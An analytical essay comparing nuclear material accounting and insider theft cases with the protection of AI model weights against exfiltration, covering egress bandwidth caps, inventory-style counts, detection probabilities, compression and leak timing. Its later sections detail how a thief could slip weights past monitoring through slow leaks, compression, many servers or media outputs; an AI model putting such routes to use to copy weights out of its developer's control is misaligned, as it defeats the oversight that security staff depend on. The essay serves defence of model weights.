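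The operator addressed the discrepancy by taking the equipment apart. It dismantled eight glove boxes between 1996 and 2000, according to Uematsu, Kashiro and Tobita (2002), *Dismantling of Gloveboxes for MOX Fuel Fabrication by a Glovebox Dismantling Facility*. Each took 50 to 100 workdays, depending mainly on how much powder was inside. The work ended about twelve years after the plant opened and six years after the public dispute. The paper gives no final figure for the discrepancy.

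A separate discrepancy arose at Tokai's reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. In January 2003 the government announced that the plant's plutonium total since 1977 was 206 kilograms short, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* reports that officials thought 94 kilograms had gone into waste water unmeasured and 29 kilograms had decayed into another element. In April the government reduced the discrepancy to 59 kilograms and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium from the plant.

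Even the revised figure of 59 kilograms is more than seven significant quantities. But the plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium over a quarter century, and a constant measurement error of less than 1 percent could produce a discrepancy that large.

### Insiders in the known cases

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, found that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, someone was found with bulk material, such as powder, that no facility had noticed was missing. Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders took this material too, because outsiders would have had trouble removing it unnoticed.

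The inference is convincing for a well-guarded site, where an intruder has to get through fences and locked doors and usually leaves traces. It is weaker for some Russian sites in the early 1990s. Mytsykov describes unlit stretches of perimeter at one factory and, at another site, nuclear material in a building with no alarm, no guard and inadequate locks. An outsider might have entered and left such a site unnoticed. In one of Mytsykov's cases, police caught an unemployed man with 5.1 kilograms of uranium-238. Analysts traced it to a weapons institute in the same town, but investigators never discovered who had taken it out.

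Insiders also work together. Bunn and Sagan cite a group at a large Russian weapons facility who tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1998, which might have been enough for a bomb. Russia's security service said it had foiled the attempt. In a survey of nuclear security experts, however, nobody rated an insider conspiracy as a highly credible threat. A conspiracy can cause several safeguards to miss the same theft, and the two-person rule offers little protection if both people are involved.

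### Thefts that never come to light

The IAEA has collected reports of lost, stolen and trafficked material in its Incident and Trafficking Database since 1993. By the end of 2025 it had recorded 4,626 incidents, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Most of the lost and stolen items were radioactive sources from industry or medicine, which can look valuable as scrap. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 incidents were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. The print version adds that only 14 percent of all incidents involved nuclear material. Enriched uranium and plutonium are much rarer still. By 2019, enriched uranium had featured in 12 trafficking incidents and plutonium in two, according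 to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*.

These numbers can't show how often slow theft succeeds, because a theft enters the database only if someone discovers it and a government chooses to report it. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. They reported 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents. The IAEA has too little information about roughly 1,120 other incidents since 1993 to judge whether anyone intended harm.

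The number of known slow thefts doesn't show how many went unnoticed. Ten known cases would suggest about one undetected theft if nine in ten eventually come to light, but about ninety if only one in ten does. Some cases come to light by chance, as Smirnov's did when he greeted people at a railway station who were of interest to the police.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. BusinessLive's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024) quotes the IAEA's view that most trafficking incidents are "amateur" or opportunistic. That may be true of all trafficking, but amateurs are also easier to catch. Almost 55 percent of the recorded thefts happened during transport, which may well be the weakest point, but people also notice a missing vehicle sooner than a few missing grams of powder.

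Some thefts take years to surface. Bellona, an environmental group, reports that traffic police in the Russian city of Izhevsk found two kilograms of uranium in the boot of a car. It may have been part of 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium stolen from a plant in Glazov a decade earlier.

Inventory differences cannot show how much material was stolen, because they include losses such as plutonium stuck in glove boxes and uranium that went down a drain. Counting only proven thefts would leave out any thefts like Smirnov's for which no one was ever arrested.

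### What the known cases can establish

Smirnov's case shows that an insider at a working nuclear plant can make at least 25 removals and reach his goal quantity without setting off an alarm. Every seizure of bulk material that no facility has reported missing is also evidence that accounting failed somewhere. Mytsykov describes a very basic failure at the Russian weapons centre Chelyabinsk-70, where a storekeeper stole 5.5 kilograms of unenriched uranium, along with platinum and other metals. Investigators could not determine whether the store had a shortage because nobody had ever taken an inventory.

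The cases also support the earlier concern about false alarms. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee and set off several sensors. They reached a building full of weapons-grade uranium and had time to hammer on its wall before anyone came. Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and that the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them.

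Tests are better evidence of detection probabilities than thefts are, because the number of attempts is known. Mytsykov describes a trial at a Russian weapons factory in which people tried to carry material past the sentries, who missed one in every two or three. A security expert from Livermore told Bunn about carrying a radioactive sample through a portal monitor, a detector that people walk through at an exit. The monitor missed the sample three times out of five, although the manufacturer had chosen a sample it was confident the monitor would detect.

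Even a monitor that misses 60 percent of attempts would almost certainly detect at least one of 25 removals if its misses were independent, but they may not be. At a Russian institute in the mid-2000s, Bunn saw two portal monitors in the corridor to a vault, an American one and a less sensitive Russian one. Every Thursday, work in the building next door released enough radiation to set off the American monitor, so staff switched it off for the day. All the insiders knew this, but a performance test on any other day would not have revealed it.

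## Why copying model weights leaves nothing missing

Material accounting relies on the conservation of matter. When a thief takes plutonium from a glove box, the remaining stock is smaller than the books say, even if nobody can measure it well enough to notice. A thief who copies model weights leaves the owner's file intact, so there is no shortage to measure.

### An inventory difference of zero

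Suppose a company took inventory of its weights the way a plant takes inventory of its plutonium. It starts the month with one file of 1.56 terabytes, the size of the Kimi K3 download, and adds and removes nothing. At the end of the month, staff find 1.56 terabytes. The inventory difference is zero no matter how many people copied the file.

In the formula for inventory checks, the chance of an alarm rises with the loss, M. Copying a file removes nothing, so M is zero however much data leaves. Even with better measurement, the chance of detecting the theft is therefore no higher than the chance of a false alarm.

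Staff can also calculate the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and compare it with the one on record. A match shows that nobody has altered the weights, which is useful against sabotage. An intact seal on a container of plutonium shows that the plutonium is still inside and so nobody else has it, but a matching hash doesn't show whether anyone has copied the file.

Conservation also lets a plant discover a theft that everyone missed at the time. Guards may overlook all 134 removals of 15 grams, but the stock will still be 2 kilograms short at the next inventory. If no record was made when model weights were copied, examining the original later cannot reveal the theft. An insider who controls those records is therefore more dangerous than one who keeps a plant's books, because an independent team can always remeasure the plutonium.

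Attackers have already copied other data from AI companies for long periods. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes how attackers stole prompts, the text users send to a model, from three companies that host models. The users still had their prompts, so nothing was missing. Prompts are tiny compared with weights, though, so stealing weights over months would require moving far more data.

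### Copies, accesses and bytes

A company can count other things that a theft might change.

| What staff count | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on the company's own systems | An unauthorised copy stored inside the company | Copies outside, and data that leave without forming a full copy inside |
| Accesses to the weights | Someone opening the file without a good reason | Theft by a person or server whose work requires access |
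| Bytes leaving the protected system | A large or unusual transfer | Data hidden in permitted traffic, and routes that nobody measures |

Counting copies is the closest equivalent to counting containers, except that staff look for an extra item instead of a missing one. It works best against an insider who accumulates data on the site before removing it. Access counts are harder to interpret because an inference server has to read the weights to run the model. Byte counts have a similar problem because inference providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

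Their paper also lists routes that bypass the inference server. For example, a developer with valid credentials might transfer a complete model to outside storage. Encrypted backups are another concern, because a thief who already has one needs only the key to read it. A typical 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, so counting bytes would not reveal its theft, and the company has to guard its keys as strictly as the weights.

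None of the three counts would reveal distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. In September 2026, US agencies warned that six China-based companies had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without copying its weights, so Rinberg and colleagues consider it a separate problem that needs different defences.

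They do recommend one rule that restores a kind of balance. Every message leaving an inference server must match a request that came in, so any unmatched message is a definite discrepancy, like a missing container. The rule stops a server from sending data that nobody requested, but a thief's accomplice can also send requests. The company therefore still has to monitor the replies and verify its customers' identities.

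### How much a thief needs

A thief who has half the plutonium for a bomb can still use it by adding material from elsewhere, but a model will not normally run from half its weights file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a partial copy is "far less valuable" than a complete one.

If that is right, it helps the defender. A company that stops a leak after 30 percent of the weights have left may have lost almost nothing of value, whereas a plant that stops a thief at the same point has lost 30 percent of its material until it is recovered. Brown and colleagues therefore count a theft as failed if the defender detects it before the last portion leaves. If the chance of detection is p each day and the theft takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With a 0.01 chance of detection per day, a 30-day theft succeeds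 74 percent of the time and a year-long one 3 percent.

This is the same calculation as for repeated removals of plutonium, and it also assumes that detection is independent from day to day. If there is a 20 percent chance that the monitoring cannot detect this thief at all, the year-long theft has a 22 percent chance of success.

How much a thief needs to copy is also uncertain. A thief can compress the weights and later recover much of the lost performance with further training, so the goal quantity is the smallest copy that is still useful, which may be far smaller than the original file. The range of plausible figures is much wider for weights than for plutonium, where official figures range from 2 to 8 kilograms.

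Any gram of plutonium can also replace another of the same quality, whereas a thief of model weights needs each part and gains nothing from stealing the same part twice. If the owner changes the model during the theft, the old and new parts may not fit together. Brown and colleagues study a "moving target" defence based on changing what the thief is trying to collect, although they consider watermarking more promising.

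### Exact counts of uncertain traffic

Bytes are much easier to measure than plutonium. A network device can count them exactly, while a plutonium measurement can miss material held up in pipes or rely on a scale that reads slightly low. It is harder to know how many bytes should have left, because legitimate traffic varies from day to day.

Suppose a service sends out an average of 1,000 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 50 gigabytes. A leak of 5 gigabytes a day adds only a tenth of a standard deviation. If the daily variations are independent, the formula for adding up balances shows that staff would need 1,082 days to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the leak with a 5 percent false alarm rate. By then 5.4 terabytes will have left, more than three times the size of the Kimi K3 file. If the stolen data replace part of the normal traffic instead of adding to it, the total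 does not change.

Staff therefore have to examine what the traffic contains as well as its volume. Rinberg and colleagues think the defender has two advantages: weights are large, and a model's operations and output are largely predictable. The attacker's main advantage is that users expect to make an enormous number of requests every day.

### What late detection can still achieve

Police recovered Smirnov's uranium by searching his bag at a railway station. If he had been carrying a drive of model weights, they could have seized the drive but could not have shown that it held the only copy. A thief can also sell the same weights to any number of buyers, whereas selling uranium leaves the thief with less of it.

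In 1987, Sicherman listed four benefits of late detection for nuclear material. It can help staff find the cause of an alarm, speed up recovery, prevent a wrong response to a threat and, if no alarm occurs, provide assurance that there was no theft. Some of these benefits carry over to model weights better than others.

Finding the cause still lets the company close the route and remove the insider's access before the next theft. Brown and colleagues also recommend forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that help the owner trace the source of a leaked copy. They found these marks cheap and effective, but the owner first has to find a leaked copy.

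Threats are harder to judge when nothing is missing. If someone claims to have stolen plutonium and demands money, the plant can take inventory. A company facing the same claim about its weights could ask for a sample of the numbers and compare it with the original. A match would show that the claimant has at least that part of the file, but a refusal to supply a sample would prove very little.

Because copying leaves nothing missing, the biggest difficulty is confirming that no theft has occurred. A plant that finds no significant difference in its nuclear inventory can at least estimate how much material might have been lost unnoticed. Finding a set of weights intact provides no basis for a similar estimate, and clean access logs help only if they cover every route and nobody has tampered with them.

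Companies that discover other kinds of data theft late can sometimes make the stolen data useless. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that criminals breached Fireworks, which supplies AI systems to other companies, and stole billing information and secrets that give access to accounts. Fireworks began revoking the compromised credentials, which stops them from working. A company can't disable stolen weights this way, because they will run on any suitable computer without the owner's permission.

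### Fast, intermediate and slow leaks

How much a company can do about a leak depends on how long the leak takes. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three regimes, each of which has an approximate nuclear equivalent.

| Regime | Duration | What the defender can do | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Over before people can intervene | Rely on limits that are already in place | Abrupt theft |
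| Intermediate | Days or weeks | Detect the leak and try to stop it | Protracted theft |
| Slow | Months or years | Detect it, or replace the model before the leak is complete | Protracted theft, but of something that loses value |

A fast leak only partly matches abrupt theft. In the example of a fast leak, an attacker controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each at the same time. For a file of 1.56 terabytes, that is 156 megabytes per server. The theft is quick, but it consists of thousands of small removals, each of which may look harmless. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt from protracted theft by the number of acts, and its definition of protracted theft assumes that small removals happen one after another. An attacker using many servers in parallel can make small removals without the delay that gives a nuclear plant time to respond.

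An insider who copies all the weights to a portable drive in one evening commits an abrupt theft in both senses. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case. They analyze leaks through a model's responses and assume that nobody steals hardware or uploads the weights from a developer's laptop.

The defender can also move the boundaries between the regimes. A leak that takes six hours is fast for a company whose staff need a day to respond, but intermediate for one that can isolate a server within minutes. During an intermediate leak, staff can reduce the output that suspicious users receive, question them and quarantine machines. The boundary between intermediate and slow leaks depends partly on how soon a better model appears.

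Plutonium has no real equivalent of the slow regime. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a thief who takes ten years to collect enough of it still ends up with a dangerous amount. Making a nuclear thief take smaller portions can therefore hurt the plant as well as help it, because its accounting is weakest against gradual losses. With model weights, any detection scheme makes the attacker choose between being caught and leaking at a rate the scheme cannot detect. Rinberg and colleagues want that rate to be so low that the model may no longer be valuable when the theft is complete.

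### Do stolen weights lose their value?

There is good evidence that old models lose value quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest for newly achieved scores, at 66 percent a quarter, and slowed to 32 percent two years later. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

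Stealing the weights does not avoid this problem, because the thief still has to pay for the computers that run them. Someone who finished stealing o3 after 18 months might have a model that costs hundreds of times as much to run as a newer one of similar ability. OpenAI's price presumably included some profit, so the thief's costs would be lower than 30 cents, but hardly 700 times lower.

Other estimates of the decline are smaller. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices adjusted for quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, which means that they roughly halved. If the value of a stolen model fell at the same rate as these prices, the remaining share would be:

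| Estimate | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, 13-fold a year | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |
| *The Price of Progress*, lower figure, 5-fold a year | 45% | 20% | 4% |
| Zhu, about 2-fold a year | 69% | 48% | 23% |

Roodman and Bye's figure is probably the most relevant for a thief who wants to sell the model, because buyers can compare the stolen model with the cheapest alternative. But they call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer reasoning models use so much more text for each one. An old model that can do useful work may therefore keep its value longer than one would expect from its test scores.

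Free alternatives reduce the value further. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months. Barry finds a longer gap for cyber capabilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

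If these gaps persist, a thief who starts on the day of a model's release and takes a year will finish months after a free equivalent appears. A thief who takes three months will finish at about the time the best open-weight model catches up overall, but three or four months before one catches up on cyber capabilities. A leak that takes "months" can therefore still do harm. Someone who steals a model before its release has an even longer lead.

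The claim is even weaker when the concern is danger rather than money. A model's market value depends on what else is available, but the harm it can do depends on its abilities and on how well people can defend against them. A model that can help someone carry out a serious attack can still do so after a better model comes out, just as 2 kilograms of stolen plutonium remain as dangerous after someone else acquires 8.

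Falling costs can even make the danger more widespread. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card are at most a year behind the frontier. Abilities that only a few companies have today may soon be available to anyone with a good home computer. But this would happen even without theft, so it also reduces the danger added by a theft that takes years.

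The danger of stolen weights depends on whether other people can already use the same ability without supervision. GPT-5.6 Luna may be cheap, but OpenAI can refuse requests and close accounts, and nobody can do that to a thief who runs a model privately. A low price for a supervised service is therefore weak evidence that stolen weights have become harmless. An equally capable open-weight model is much better evidence, since its users can also run it privately. By Barry's figures, open-weight models catch up in general cyber capabilities after six or seven months, but they may never catch up on an ability that developers deliberately keep out of them.

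A company that relies on slowing theft down therefore has to decide which loss it wants to prevent. Making a theft take a year may be enough to protect its sales. But if the model has a dangerous ability that no open model has, even a delay of several years may not be enough, and the company has to detect and stop the leak before the thief has a usable copy.

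## Capping how much data can leave

An egress limit restricts how many bytes can leave the part of a data centre that holds a model's weights. It applies to the network link between the inference servers and everything outside them, and it counts every outgoing byte, whether it belongs to a customer's answer, a log file or stolen weights. Incoming data, such as customers' questions, does not count towards the limit.

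Most of the methods described so far depend on somebody noticing something, but an egress limit works even if nobody does. If a link can carry only 10 gigabytes a day, even a thief who controls every server behind it would need at least 156 days to send out a file the size of Kimi K3, which is 1.56 terabytes.

In physical protection terms, the limit provides delay. Unlike a locked door, a slow link delays an employee who has the key as much as anyone else. However, the limit cannot be lower than the traffic customers need, because their answers use the same link. It also does not slow theft by routes that avoid the link, such as carrying out a drive.

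### From a proposal to a draft standard

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Most files worth stealing, such as emails or source code, are small, but model weights are so large that a company might be able to answer all its customers and still send out less data than the weights contain.

Whether this is possible depends on how much text a model generates over its life. Greenblatt was optimistic because he expected the text that passes through a company's best model to be at most ten or a hundred times its training text. By a common rule of thumb, developers get the most capable model for their money by training it on about 20 tokens, or short pieces of text, for every parameter. If customers were going to use the model for vastly more text than that, the company would do better to spend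 more on training a better one. Much of the text passing through the model would be text it reads, which never has to leave.

Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 of 100 terabytes that writes a short book for each of the world's 8 billion people. At 100,000 tokens per book and two bytes per token, the books would take up 1,600 terabytes, or 16 times the model's size. If the company could compress them to 0.1 bits per token, only 10 terabytes would have to leave, a tenth of the model's size. But 10 terabytes is more than six times the size of Kimi K3, so the result depends heavily on how big the model is.

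To achieve this compression, Greenblatt proposed an inner data centre that holds the weights and an outer one that deals with customers. Each would run a copy of a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. The inner site would send only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions, and the outer site would reconstruct the full answer. Rejected drafts and hidden reasoning would stay at the inner site.

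The count also needs protection. Greenblatt suggested splitting the signal in the cable among several monitors made from different hardware. The monitors would have no internet connection, and staff could read their displays directly. This is the same precaution as having people the insider cannot influence carry out an inventory. The cable should also be physically too slow to carry the weights quickly, in case all the monitors fail.

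Greenblatt, who claimed no expertise in security, saw about a 25 percent chance that such limits could cheaply force a thief to break the data centre's physical security. He saw about a 60 percent chance that they would be a useful line of defence without any such guarantee. Even a perfect limit would not stop an intruder from using the model on the data centre's own servers.

Greenblatt later found the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers, especially OpenAI, had moved toward smaller models that do more reasoning for each answer. A smaller model's weights take less time to steal over the same link. The extra reasoning adds little to outgoing traffic, since customers do not usually need to see it. Not all of the biggest models have shrunk (Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters), but companies also serve many small models, which a limit protects less well.

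In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems, as part of its protections for Claude Opus 4. The announcement gives no figures for the limits. The company expected to lower them over time, until stealing the weights before anyone noticed became very difficult. Its systems could also block traffic when unusual network use suggested a theft. Anthropic was therefore using the limits to gain more time to detect a theft.

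In the accompanying report, Anthropic called the control experimental and described it as a step toward air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. The control had already helped the company, because staff had to find out what data was leaving its systems before they could limit it. Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions to its security controls in general. The protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers.

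RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights, based on the attackers each level should withstand. These attackers range from opportunistic criminals to the most capable states. Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly defeat those states' highest-priority operations. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, acknowledges that current best practice at AI companies does not reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it.

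*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for that security level. The assumed adversary is equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Under the draft, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that run only approved software. Hardware caps how fast data can leave an enclave, so the cap holds "even if attempts go undetected". Each company sets its own cap based on the model's size and how long a theft would have to take for the stolen weights to be useless.

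Thiergart and colleagues state that this works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. Otherwise, the company needs other controls. The condition is easier to meet under the draft than for a public chatbot, because an SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. Its main purpose is to protect a company's own AI research, so the draft does not show that a cap this strict could work for a service with a billion users.

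A limit low enough to stop a thief also stops the company from moving its own weights. The draft therefore requires staff to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, which may make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The keys to such drives are small enough to get out under any cap, so they need separate protection. The draft calls for the chips that run the model to keep their keys in protected hardware.

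### A daily cap and a lifetime total

A daily cap makes a theft over the network protracted instead of abrupt, but doesn't stop it. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who goes unnoticed for two years can take 7.3 terabytes, enough for more than four copies of Kimi K3.

Capping the running total over the model's life stops even a patient thief. If the company lets only 1 terabyte leave over a link between training the model and retiring it, nobody can send out a 1.56-terabyte file that way. Like an inventory, the running total includes every small removal, however long ago it happened, but it has almost none of the measurement error of an inventory difference.

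The company has to compare this total with the goal quantity, the smallest copy that is still useful. If a thief could shrink Kimi K3 to a tenth of its size, the total would have to stay below 156 gigabytes. If the company had good evidence that a thief could use only 1 percent of the traffic, for example, it could raise that limit to 15.6 terabytes.

The total must also cover every site that holds a copy. Suppose ten data centres hold the same weights and each has a lifetime limit of 1 terabyte. A thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each. Each site would lose 156 gigabytes, well within its limit, and the thief would have the whole model.

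Some of those sites may belong to other companies, such as the cloud platforms that offer Claude. Anthropic's 2025 report requires partners to have equivalent security. Its examples include audit logs and approval for access, but not bandwidth limits. If a company cannot get a reliable count from a partner, it has to give that partner a fixed share of the total and assume the partner has used all of it.

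A lifetime cap is harder to keep to than a daily one. When a model reaches its lifetime cap, the company has to stop the service, replace the model or accept more risk. The most popular models will reach it first, so managers will want to raise the cap just when the model is earning the most. They may also be tempted to reset the count to zero after each update. That is safe only if stolen parts of the old model are of no use in copying the new one, but a minor update may leave most of the weights almost unchanged.

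### How long a theft takes

If the total is too high to rule out a theft, the company depends on detecting it in time. Brown and colleagues estimate how long the thief needs with a short formula:

Days needed = effective size of the model ÷ data the thief can use per day

The effective size is the goal quantity. As before, the thief's chance of success is (1 − p) raised to the number of days, where p is the chance of detection per day. The thief can normally use only a small part of the traffic, because customers would notice if their answers turned into nonsense.

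Suppose a 1-terabyte model produces 1 terabyte of traffic a day, and a thief can use 1 percent of that traffic to smuggle out the weights. The thief can take 10 gigabytes a day and needs 100 days to copy the whole model. If p, the daily chance of detection, is 0.02, the thief has a 13 percent chance of finishing undetected. According to *Defending Against Model Weight Exfiltration Through Inference Verification*, checks on outgoing answers could hold the usable share below 0.5 percent. That would more than double the time the thief needs.

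Brown and colleagues found in tests that a thief could shrink the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model 16-fold with little loss of ability, though a larger model lost more. That reduction is measured from 16 bits per parameter. Kimi K3's file already uses only about 4.5 bits, so compressing it to the same number of bits per parameter would make it about four times smaller.

| Reduction in size | Days needed | Thief's chance of success |
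|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 13% |
| 4-fold | 25 | 60% |
| 16-fold | 6 | 88% |

The type of output matters at least as much. Brown and colleagues also make rough estimates for a model like GPT-4, with 3.6 terabytes of weights. The times below assume the upper end of these estimates, where the thief controls 200,000 of 100 million daily accounts and can use a tenth of what those accounts receive.

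| What each user receives per day | Time to leak the full weights | Time if the weights shrink 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

With a 0.001 chance of detection per day, also their estimate, the thief in the top row succeeds 0.2 percent of the time with the full weights and 83 percent with the smaller copy. The bottom row leaves hardly any time for detection. A company can avoid this by generating voice, images and video on separate servers that do not hold the language model's weights, so that the link out of the language model's servers needs to carry only text.

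### Whether going slowly raises the risk of detection

The formula for the chance of success assumes that p is the same every day, however much data the thief takes. Brown and colleagues list this among the limitations of their model, since more activity might attract more attention. Applying the hazards used earlier for plutonium thefts shows how much the chance of success depends on this assumption. The next table does this for the theft of 1 terabyte, assuming a 0.02 daily chance of detection when the thief takes 10 gigabytes a day.

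| Hazard per day | Success at 20 GB a day | Success at 10 GB a day | Success at 5 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same at every rate | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| Proportional to the rate | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Proportional to the square of the rate | 2% | 13% | 36% |

In the top row, a cap that slows the thief from 10 gigabytes a day to 5 is very effective. In the middle row, the cap doesn't change the chance of detection, because the theft takes twice as long but is half as noticeable each day. In the bottom row, the thief is safer at 5 gigabytes a day and would have chosen to go slowly even without a cap.

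Alarms triggered by traffic volume probably belong in the bottom row, because a small leak is hidden by normal variation. Searches for intruders and audits of who has access are closer to the top row, because they may find a compromised server however much it is leaking. Lowering the cap therefore helps a company much more if it also has safeguards that do not depend on volume.

A 20 percent chance of a blind spot would also raise the success rate of the 100-day theft from 13 to 31 percent.

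The formula also leaves out the time staff need to find the leak and close it. If they need five days, the thief who takes 100 days still succeeds only 15 percent of the time, but the thief who takes about six days succeeds 97.5 percent of the time, because staff would have to notice almost at once to stop the theft. Staff who suspect a leak can sharply lower the cap before they know which server is responsible, although customers will notice.

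### Making legitimate output smaller

A company could set a lower cap if the answers it sends customers took up less space. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, guesses that OpenAI generates about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 terabyte. At those sizes, if the cap equaled normal traffic, a thief who could use the whole link could take the model in about a day.

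*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such text can be compressed. Its basic method is close to Greenblatt's. The sender and receiver run the same small model, which predicts each next token. More likely tokens get shorter codes, so better predictions mean fewer bits. Extra training on the topic of the conversation improves the small model's predictions.

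The researchers also tried two methods that change the answer. In one, the large model rewrites its answer as briefly as it can before compressing it. In the other, the small model drafts an answer, asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and then revises the draft. Only the ten replies, at one bit each, have to cross the link, because the site with the large model can also run the small one and work out what it would ask.

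| Method | Compressed size, as a share of the original | Days to leak 1 terabyte over the whole link | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 | Any |
| Predictions from a general model | 0.18 | 6 | Real conversations with chatbots |
| Predictions from a model trained on the topic | 0.09 | 11 | Real conversations with chatbots |
| Short rewrite, then compression | 0.034 to 0.039 | 26 to 29 | Competition mathematics |
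| Ten yes-or-no questions | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 250 to 1,700 | Mathematics, science and coding tests |

The method in the last row often fails, despite its impressive result. On problems that only the stronger models could solve at first, it corrected 23 to 72 percent of the small model's wrong answers on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Much of this improvement did not come from the large model. When the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most tests and better on two of the eight. The large model was also given the correct answer before it replied, which would not happen in real use. Rinberg considers the method not ready for production.

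The methods that preserve the exact text are closer to practical use, but they only work if the machine that compresses the text and the machine that restores it calculate exactly the same predictions. The same model can give slightly different numbers on different machines, and one small mismatch can garble everything after it. Rinberg and colleagues divide the message into blocks so that an error spoils only one block, but they still regard reliable compression between different machines as an open problem.

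Even a tenfold reduction would help. In the earlier example, a thief stealing weights shrunk 16-fold needed about six days and succeeded 88 percent of the time. If the company compresses its output tenfold and lowers the cap to match, the same theft takes 62 days and succeeds 28 percent of the time, provided the thief can still use only 1 percent of the traffic. Without the lower cap, the thief could use the space that compression saved.

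### Rising traffic and sudden bursts

Traffic has been growing fast. A reader commenting on Rinberg's post estimated that Google was generating about 7 terabytes of text a day in July 2025, or 700 gigabytes for each of perhaps ten data centres. Google's total had doubled in the previous two months. The reader thought a large data centre might produce 1 to 10 terabytes a day by early 2026, roughly the size of a large model's weights. Rinberg largely agreed.

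These figures are a problem for Greenblatt's economic argument. At the July 2025 rate, Google generated about 100 trillion tokens a month, or 36 tokens for every parameter of a model the size of Kimi K3. The argument may still hold for a company's best model, since Google's figure covers all its models and most of the text may come from small, cheap ones. But for widely used models, keeping total lifetime output smaller than the weights looks infeasible without far better compression.

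The number of servers matters too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that a group of 72 AI chips running the model DeepSeek-R1 sends out up to about 1.4 megabytes of text a second. The model's weights take up 1.34 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so at that rate the group would take about 11 days to send out as much data as the weights contain. A hundred such groups would take less than three hours.

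A cap protects smaller secrets even less. Companies sometimes adapt a public model with a private add-on of perhaps 100 megabytes. Rinberg calculates that if a small team's servers send out 1 gigabyte a day, such an add-on could leave in 2.4 hours.

Traffic also comes in bursts. If the busiest minutes need three times the average rate, a fixed cap must be set that high, and a service that averages 1 terabyte a day could then send 3. Rinberg suggests token-bucket rate limiting, in which tokens are permissions to send data. Tokens build up at a steady rate, up to a maximum, and each outgoing byte uses one. With tokens for 1 terabyte a day and a reserve of at most 50 gigabytes, the service can handle short bursts but can never send more than 1.05 terabytes in a day.

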